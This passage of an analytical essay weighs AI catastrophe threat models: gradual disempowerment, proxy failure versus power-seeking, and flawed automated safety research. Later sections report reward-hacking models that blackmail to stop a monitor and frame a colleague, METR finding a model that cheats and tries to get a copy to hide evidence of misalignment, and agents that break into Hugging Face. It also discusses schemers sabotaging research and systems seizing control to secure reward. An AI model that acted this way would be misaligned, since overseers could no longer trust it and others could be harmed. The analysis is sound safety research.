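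A slow loss of influence is one of several ways a catastrophe could build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the first, a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or causes an unrecoverable decline. In the second, an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions might include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. For instance, an attack on hospital computers does more harm in a country where people no longer believe official announcements.

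This distinction concerns how damage builds up, so it does not separate proxy failure from power-seeking. Christiano's second story is partly accumulative, yet its systems seek influence throughout. Many of Kasirzadeh's disruptions do not involve proxies. When criminals use AI to attack a hospital, for example, the AI does what they intend.

Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, needs no final shock and could end in an economy that works very well for something other than people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent to blame. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after development, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

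### Whether a proxy is to blame

Production is a proxy in Critch's story. Firms pursue it because it once benefited their owners and customers, and they keep pursuing it after it no longer does.

Gradual disempowerment is only partly a case of proxy failure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and states already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively, which is ordinary proxy failure. But they also argue that growth and welfare could stop rising together even if nobody pursued growth any harder.

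In a simple model, an economy divides 100 units of resources between people and machines to maximize output. At first it needs both, and output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. The best division is 50 each, which gives an output of 50. People get half the resources even if nobody cares about them, because giving them less would reduce output. Then machines become able to do everything. Each unit spent on machines now produces one unit of output, while each unit spent on people produces half a unit. The division that maximizes output now gives people nothing, and output doubles to 100.

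The objective is the same in both cases. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the proxy always omitted human welfare, but the optimiser couldn't push welfare to its minimum while production depended on people's welfare. This still counts as proxy failure, because maximising output eventually makes people worse off. Fixing it takes more than finding a better measure, though, because a government that replaced growth with a good measure of welfare might fall behind governments that kept pursuing growth.

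The example leaves out the possibility that people own the machines and vote on how to use them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That precedent is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, since an aristocrat could lose influence over the country without going hungry.

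Critch's post also describes a catastrophe with no obvious proxy. Two hostile countries build systems to detect an attack and set them to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. This would be an existential catastrophe that involved neither misaligned power-seeking nor getting what you measure, and nothing more would be needed to make it permanent.

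### Power-seeking by firms and states

Even when no AI system seeks control, something has to stop people from taking it back. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, much of that resistance comes from institutions. Companies use their wealth to shape laws, and states use AI to predict protests and suppress them before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that come to pursue their own survival and treat citizens as a nuisance to manage.

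Under Carlsmith's definition, a surveillance system that helps a government do this is not engaged in misaligned power-seeking, because the government wants it to behave that way. So humanity could lose control without misaligned power-seeking by AI, but power-seeking would still be involved.

Much then depends on whether any people are still in charge. If a few leaders direct the state, only they have kept their power. That could be an existential catastrophe if it lasted and they used their power badly, but better-aligned AI might only make them harder to remove. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a further possibility, that power passes to the AI systems themselves and no leader remains who wants to hold on to it.

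Humans might lose control to AI systems even if none of those systems seeks it. A budgeting system could move money to whichever departments raise revenue, a security system could break up protests because it is supposed to prevent disorder, and an advisory system could recommend delaying an election because it predicts riots. Together these systems would keep AI in control, though none of them plans to.

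As with market selection, Mauricio could keep his claim only by counting a pattern as power-seeking even though no system intends it. That would make the claim almost true by definition, since any arrangement that lasts must have something preserving it. If he doesn't count such patterns, this case would be an exception to his claim, assuming it could really last.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares gradual disempowerment with three mechanisms described by Bales. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's ability to get things worth having. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination clearly involves AI systems wielding power against people. The paper also argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, so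 handing them much of the work need not be a loss in itself.

| Scenario | Is a proxy to blame? | Who seeks power? | What makes the result permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web | Yes, production | Automated firms | Dependence on defended facilities, then extinction |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, because growth stops depending on people | Firms and states, or possibly nobody | People lose economic, cultural and political influence together |
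| Accumulative catastrophe | Sometimes | Varies with the disruption | A collapse too deep for recovery |
| Automatic retaliation | Not obviously | Rival states | Everyone dies |

### Would well-aligned advisers prevent it?

Carl Shulman, commenting on Critch's post, thought that these scenarios would basically be blocked if each AI system were well aligned with its user. Honest and extremely capable AI advisers would tell governments that the present course would kill everyone, including their leaders. The United States and its main allies produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion annual output at the time, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. There are few enough of them to strike a bargain, and they are rich enough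 to accept a large cost for safety. Shulman acknowledged that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Christiano pressed Critch on what would happen inside a single company. He argued that a well-aligned automated chief executive would automate and trade as fast as its competitors but spend the proceeds on what the shareholders want. If it saw disaster coming, it would explain the danger to the board.

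Critch answered that the board might already have told the AI system to stop asking. In his scenario, regular meetings slow the company down, so the directors let the system act alone, even after it warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement. Critch considered this a failure of bargaining between companies whose AI systems mostly do as they are told. Christiano considered it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want.

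If Christiano is right, the Production Web would need misaligned AI, but misaligned AI need not seek power. An AI adviser trained on its users' approval might fail to warn them of danger because they give low ratings to bad news. It would be misaligned, and its silence could contribute to a catastrophe, but it need not be trying to gain or keep power. Shulman's objection therefore supports Mauricio less than it first appears to. It shows that trustworthy advice could prevent the catastrophe, but training an adviser on a bad proxy, such as user approval, could make its advice untrustworthy.

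### Competition and the cost of human control

Christiano also doubted that companies would fall far behind their competitors by looking after people. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income while one saves only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%. Competition changes the world quickly only if the advantage is large, as in the earlier example of market selection.

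Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but thought that ignoring human values would bring a bigger advantage early on. He imagined a business culture devoted to efficiency taking hold in one country, and rivals copying it to keep up. Christiano asked why people in that culture would gain more influence than people who cared about human welfare and invested just as carefully, and the two did not settle the question.

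Christiano's calculation covers the cost of providing for people, but keeping them in control could cost much more. A very rich economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. But if a person has to approve each decision in a company whose competitors make thousands of decisions a second, the company may not survive. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument mainly on this cost of keeping people in control. Owners could reduce it by setting broad aims and leaving the details to AI, but that works only if the systems pursue those aims faithfully.

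Competition can also give people a reason to preserve human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may gradually remove people from their decisions. It suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons, because fully autonomous ones would be more dangerous for everyone. Each side would still need a way to check what the other was doing.

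### When interests diverge

Shulman's argument is strongest when disaster would kill everyone, because rulers and shareholders then have the same reason as anyone else to prevent it. It is weaker for relative disempowerment, which some rulers and shareholders might welcome. An AI adviser that serves a ruler faithfully could explain how automated police would make it safe to ignore voters. A citizen's AI adviser could warn her, but she may have no bargaining power left.

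This affects how much alignment would reduce the risk. In a 2021 discussion, Shulman thought that aligning individual systems reasonably well with their users would eliminate most of it. In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures to give up control would lead to human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. These estimates are his own judgement, not results from a model or survey.

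Good advice could weaken people's control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its answers affect how quickly this happens. A developer might therefore check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but later use will change how much harm an answer can do. Users can lose control this way without being deceived, even if the system has no interest in being trusted.

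*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a correct measure of human welfare can have an incentive to leave people with only formal authority, and compares this to Tocqueville's picture of a mild government that keeps its citizens in permanent childhood. The paper treats this and the slow drift of institutions as independent routes to the same end, which it takes as a reason to worry more about the end than about how people reach it. That is sensible advice for deciding what to protect, but it does not settle the dispute with Mauricio, who would count an agent that weakens people's ability to overrule it as seeking power.

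### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out how people react. He finds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

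He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries would probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over its companies.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument already contains an answer to each point. Strikes work because employers need workers, and uprisings can work because soldiers may refuse to fire, but AI would remove both kinds of dependence. Countries that hold back may protect their citizens for a while, but the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence. Jedlička's own examples are not very encouraging either, since he says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

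His criticism is stronger as a point about timing. AI will not replace everyone at once, so people could organise while firms still need many of them and armies are still made up of humans. Kulveit and colleagues say little about this period, and their argument that the loss of control would be permanent depends on people not organising during it. People might not, since in relative disempowerment most of them could be getting richer in those years.

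Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe. He expects that merely anticipating extremely advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, perhaps through conflict between groups that depend on AI and groups that AI has displaced. Such a conflict might stop a gradual loss of control, but it would also give governments a strong reason to automate their police and armies sooner.

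## Flawed safety research as an indirect route to catastrophe

Proxy failure could contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI company uses AI systems to study whether its next, more capable system is safe. If the company has trained these research systems to produce work that reviewers approve, the work may be convincing but wrong, and the company may release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which requires people across a whole society to lose influence, this route could begin with one company's mistaken judgement.

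### From a wrong result to a dangerous successor

AI companies have a reason to hand safety research over to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries that AI will help develop more capable systems faster while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the companies have effectively admitted that they will have to give safety work to AI once AI systems start improving themselves.

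Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue the plan could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

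| Step | Does it require power-seeking? |
|---|---|
| 1. A developer gives much of its safety research to AI systems | No |
| 2. Training rewards these systems for work that reviewers approve | No |
| 3. Reviewers miss errors in the work that is hardest to check | No |
| 4. The developer concludes from this work that the successor is safe | No |
| 5. The developer deploys the successor with a fault nobody found | No |
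| 6. The fault leads to a permanent catastrophe | Possibly, in the successor |

The third step is more likely with AI systems than with human researchers. Training on approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe a system that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

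The fourth step can go wrong even if each piece of research is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, then gives it ten tests. A safe system always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the successor passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a scheming system pass them all, the figure is about 17%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be common in automated research, because copies of one model do much of the work and inherit the same blind spots.

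### When trial and error stops working

Scientists have usually found their mistakes by continuing to experiment. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake this way, because the first clear sign of it could be a catastrophe.

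Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes this argument more generally. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for alignment, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

In one such case, training hides a problem instead of fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and customers gradually get a worse product. Wentworth expects human feedback to have the same effect on AI: it will probably fix some problems at first, but it will make the rest harder to see.

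People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the person shares it online without asking whether anyone could easily turn it into a bomb. The AI system would have answered truthfully, but it had no reason to raise the subject. Testing the generator would not have revealed the danger either.

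Wentworth then quotes Christiano's first story as a more fundamental reason why trial and error fails. Engineers in other fields usually know what they want, but working out what people want is a central part of alignment. He therefore uses "you get what you measure" to explain why people fail to correct a fault, which is the question Mauricio's argument depends on.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, a reply from later that year, argues instead that reasoning without experiments accumulates errors, so researchers cannot expect to solve alignment by thought alone and should try to make trial and error possible. Wentworth's examples do not rule this out, since the executive could survey customers instead of relying on the dashboard. Human feedback does the most damage when reviewers' approval is the only evidence anyone collects.

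### Research that is hard to check and research that AI sabotages

Carlsmith separates two ways automated safety research could mislead people. In one, the work is hard to check. An AI system with no hidden plan might flatter its reviewers' biases, cheat on a test, or produce something nobody knows how to judge. In the other, the system is scheming to gain power and sabotages the work.

Guarding against sabotage requires much stricter checks. A manager's review process might catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. Developers can also catch a system that only seeks approval by giving it a test in which cheating earns a higher score, because the system will cheat. A saboteur can accept the lower score to keep its reviewers' trust. It can also withhold good research it could do, which no check of the submitted work would reveal.

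If the AI system doing the research deliberately sabotages it, power-seeking is present from the start, and Mauricio can count the whole route as a case of it. The dispute is about a system whose work looks honest and which aims only to get a good review.

Researchers disagree about which danger is greater. Wentworth's later post, *The case against AI control research*, criticises the emphasis on preventing AI systems from doing harm even when they try to. He thinks far more of the risk comes from other failures, including convincing but worthless safety research, than from scheming by early advanced systems. Buck Shlegeris, who works on control, replied that preventing early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research deserves a substantial share of the effort. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified the point they disagreed on but had not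 debated it.

In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and he was fairly hopeful about research that is merely hard to check. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- *Number go up*: researchers try to improve a clear measurement, such as how often a model flatters users.
- *Normal science*: researchers run experiments and argue about what the results mean, as in biology.
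- *Conceptual research*: people can only think about the work and discuss it, as in much of philosophy. Some work on threat models and safety strategies is of this kind.

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental safety research first, then using it to find better ways of checking other safety research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities, who cannot judge such work themselves, can reach the same results with the system's help. This way, developers could learn which checking methods are reliable before using them where nobody knows the answer.

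### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

AI systems can already do well when researchers give them a clear measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking, in small, publicly available models.

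For each behaviour, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the scores. The score combined three to five tests, and a method got no credit unless it improved the results on all of them. Chen and colleagues also kept one test secret and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

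The top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in the secret test for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human proposal in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the people had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck.

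One experiment came close to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of around 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than an independent test would be.

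An AI monitor confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the system resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success, though the monitor could have missed some cheating.

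The same model did badly without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the paper each agent wrote.

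They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had completed the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned these hypotheses after small, badly designed experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

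One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. A similar mistake in a safety assessment would be to check for a few signs of scheming, find none, and conclude that the system was safe.

These results show that an AI system can be good at raising a safety score but poor at interpreting the evidence. They are weaker evidence that flawed research will get past reviewers, since these reviewers caught the flaws. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed.

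But the reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. They also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. A developer studying a new kind of system might have nobody who already understands the problem. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The study covered only two questions, so it cannot show how often a less expert reviewer would make the same mistake.

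### Why measurable successes do not settle the matter

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it did little harm if the automated researchers misunderstood why a method worked, because the tests showed whether it did. No such test exists for a fault that nobody has thought of, or one that appears only when a system has enough power to do serious damage. Reviewers then have to judge whether the available tests provide any evidence about such a fault, and their approval becomes the measure of success.

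Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose behaviours that researchers already knew how to test, and they list unknown or rare failures as a way automated safety research could go wrong. They also found that improvements from training against only one test did not carry over to others. Using several tests helped, but the secret test still measured a behaviour that people had already identified.

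Progress in other fields may not help much either. A commenter on Wentworth's later post asked whether people could trust AI systems that had solved long-standing puzzles in physics or biology. The reply was that they might produce real breakthroughs where people can check the answer and worthless work where they can't, since training would reward them for appealing to reviewers' biases. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that developers can judge AI's capabilities by results such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends more on fallible human judgement and a failure may be final.

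Neither argument shows that good performance will fail to carry over. A system that learned careful reasoning from physics might apply it to safety as well, but people can't confirm this directly on questions they can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues, much like Carlsmith, propose practising on questions whose answers experts know but the reviewers don't. This would at least show how often reviewers accept convincing mistakes.

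### Threat model or risk factor

Mauricio would probably count this route as power-seeking AI if the successor takes control, and say the flawed research only explains why nobody prevented the takeover. Someone who considers proxy failure a separate threat could answer that the research system never sought power and that better feedback on its work might have prevented the disaster.

DeepMind's scheme would support Mauricio's position, because it classifies a catastrophe only by the fault in the system that causes it. If the successor seeks power because of goal misgeneralisation, the route is grouped with other cases of that kind, and the research system's specification gaming is left out.

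A *risk factor* makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe but is not enough to cause it. The term describes the research system's failure better than "threat model" does, though the six steps together are still a threat model. Bad proxies may lead to power-seeking, whereas flawed safety research can leave many kinds of fault undetected, like a scan that misses a tumour. It does no harm if the successor happens to be safe.

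A risk factor can account for most of a risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the successor has a fault that would cause an existential catastrophe if the developer deployed it. Sound research would catch 90% of such faults, leaving a 2% risk. Flawed research would catch only 30%, leaving 14%. Even if all these catastrophes involved power-seeking, proxy failure in the research would account for 12 of the 14 percentage points. That is far more serious than the "missed opportunity" Mauricio's supporter had in mind.

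The label fits less well if the successor does not seek power, because proxy failure could then be the danger as well as the reason nobody saw it. For example, flawed research might wrongly reassure a government that it can let AI systems run most of the economy in pursuit of growth, and people might then become too dependent on them to change course.

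## Evidence from trained models: whether gaming a measure leads to seeking control

Mauricio's view depends on whether gaming a measure leads AI systems to seek power, which researchers can test on a small scale. They train a model on tasks where cheating earns a high score, wait until it cheats, and then put it in unrelated situations where it could gain influence or escape oversight.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

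In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early Anthropic experiment of this kind, Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The models then occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do that.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained models on the company's own coding tasks and made sure the models knew of ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. Some models read about these tricks in each task's instructions, while others first trained on invented documents that described them. The models then learned to cheat because cheating earned reward.

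The models' cheating led to other kinds of misbehaviour, a pattern researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

MacDiarmid and colleagues weakened the link by telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The models still cheated but did not go on to misbehave more widely. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, was the most reliable remedy they tried.

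The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this kind of escalation as a general danger of training on proxies. Attempts to reproduce the escalation have had less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK government's AI Security Institute with publicly available models of several sizes. Two of their tests come close to measuring power-seeking.

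- *Monitor disruption*: a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI. The model has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping this.
- *Framing a colleague*: the model assists a trading firm, which will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is found breaking the rules. The model could invent a violation.

Blackmail in the first test is an attempt to avoid correction, and framing the manager is an attempt to gain influence. The table gives the share of trials in which models that had learned to cheat did these things.

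| Model | How it learned about the tricks | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Instructions | 1%, 2% | 18%, 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

These figures make the effect look more consistent than it was. The rows for models that learned from instructions cover only the runs with the most serious misbehaviour. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, learned to cheat from instructions but hardly changed on the wider tests. When it had both the instructions and the documents, its overall misalignment score fell. In the test of framing a colleague, the increase was significant for both Olmo models that learned from documents. But the overall misalignment score of the Olmo 7B run with the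 65% result is harder to interpret, because a comparison model given the same training with the tricks disabled also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues suggest one reason for the uneven results. Some training runs included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and models in those runs more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. These models may have memorised a trick without learning to represent themselves as cheating, which would leave less to carry over to other situations.

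Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in another public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and scored its later behaviour on ten measures of misalignment, including the two described above. In five runs, models that had learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting lowered the scores to about the level of models that had not cheated.

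Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to cheat before any training on the coding tasks. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model described cheating favorably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. They suspect that the documents strengthened an association between cheating and misalignment that the model already had.

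Inoculation prompting may not be dependable either, since Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in their models.

### Why the misbehaviour spread

These experiments support a link between gaming a measure and seeking control. But Mauricio's argument depends on a system seeking power because power would help it score, and the experiments probably don't support that, since framing a colleague at a trading firm does not help a model pass a coding test.

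Inoculation prompting, which tells a model that cheating is acceptable, removed most of the extra misbehaviour in Llama, even though it left power just as useful for scoring well. A more likely explanation than power's usefulness is that a model rewarded for doing something it regards as forbidden then tends to do other forbidden things too. If so, a bad measure would cause some models to seek power, but not as a means to a better score.

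Developers may be able to keep gaming a measure from leading to seeking control. The inoculated Llama models kept gaming their tests without becoming much more willing to blackmail or frame anyone. If companies filled the economy with models like these, the result might resemble the version of Christiano's first story in which no system seeks power. In that case, inoculation prompting would have made a takeover less likely without fixing the proxy failure.

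The tests may overstate or understate how much a model would misbehave. They give the model an obvious opportunity to misbehave, which may exaggerate what it would do in ordinary work. They also end after a short scenario, so they cannot show whether a model would look for such opportunities itself or keep what it gained. Researchers who train a model to cheat and see no wider effect have less reason to publish, so the published rates may be too high.

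### Cheating by a leading model

Researchers can observe measure-gaming in the strongest models without specially training them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its *time horizon*, the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

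METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated such cases.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
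| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. But a developer who looked only at whether each answer passed would have estimated a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the one METR's usual rule gives. The wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate might differ if the tasks were worded differently.

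Some of this cheating was power-seeking in a minor sense, because the model gained unauthorized access to get a better score. But the access was useful only for the task at hand and gave the model no power over anyone. OpenAI told METR of other incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

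That reassurance looks weaker in hindsight. OpenAI later disclosed that agents in its training runs had been using unauthorised message boards since May. (An agent here is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using a computer.) OpenAI's security staff began investigating on 5 July because the agents' activity had caused an outage the day before.

Other developers have similar problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

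### Systems that want to score well

A model might cheat because it has learned a few tricks, or because it aims for a high score and looks for whatever will produce one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen, distinguishes several types of system that pursue a high score or a closely related goal. Mallen calls them fitness-seekers because they pursue whatever makes training favour a system, much as natural selection favours fit organisms.

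- *Reward-on-the-episode seekers* want the highest reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward.
- *Return-on-the-action seekers* care only about the rewards that follow their present action.
- *Deployment influence seekers* want developers to keep using them, even if that means giving up some reward.

The return on an action at time *t* is

G(*t*) = r(*t*) + γ r(*t* + 1) + γ² r(*t* + 2) + …

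where r is the reward at each moment and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, every action has a stake in it, and the first two types behave alike. If a reward arrives halfway through, later actions gain nothing by protecting it.

Mallen finds such motives plausible because they are simple and work on every training task. A schemer, which behaves well only to serve some long-term plan, would also do well in training, but it needs the extra reasoning that scoring well is useful only as long as it serves the plan. Training never requires the schemer to use that condition, so the condition might fade away and leave a system motivated only to score well.

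He gives several reasons why fitness-seekers might stay unambitious. Developers can easily give many of them nearly everything they want, for instance by awarding a high score. They also have little reason to work together. A system that wants reward for its present task would report another copy's misconduct if reporting earned a reward, and it does not care what happens years from now.

They should also be easier to notice than schemers, because most of them cannot delay acting until a better opportunity comes. Mallen suggests giving a system full control over its own training in a sealed environment and telling it truthfully that this is a test. A system that seeks only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if developers then decide not to use the system. But the system might not believe what it is told, and developers who train against the results could end up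 with systems that hide their goals.

Whether a system would try to take control depends heavily on how long it thinks its episode lasts. If it receives its reward after a short task, it has no time to disempower anyone first, but if it treats its whole deployment as a single episode, taking control could be the surest way to get a high reward.

Suppose a system wants only a top score and expects a 98% chance of getting one by cooperating. It has reason to try to take control only if this would secure the score with a probability above 98%. Under the square-root proxy discussed earlier, a large enough prize could make a 10% chance of success worth taking. Here no prize can lower the threshold, because the system wants nothing beyond the top score. But a far more capable system might expect to succeed 99.9% of the time. It would then have a small reason to take control, even though people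 would very likely have given it the top score anyway.

Redwood Research calls this outcome enforcement. In a later essay on the risks from fitness-seekers, Mallen expects it to become a serious danger only when systems are very capable and already have a lot of power. Before then, he worries more about the flawed safety research described earlier, which needs no power-seeking, and about people or other AI systems bribing fitness-seekers to help them take power. A copy that became more ambitious while working might also pass its new goal to other copies through shared notes or memory.

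Mallen acknowledges that this analysis is speculative. If it is right, the same motive that makes systems give people "exactly what you measure" causes damage without power-seeking at first and leads to power-seeking later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while trying to pass a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the most difficult case for either side of the dispute, because the agents were pursuing a score and gained a great deal of access in the process.

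OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws, using a benchmark that required each agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

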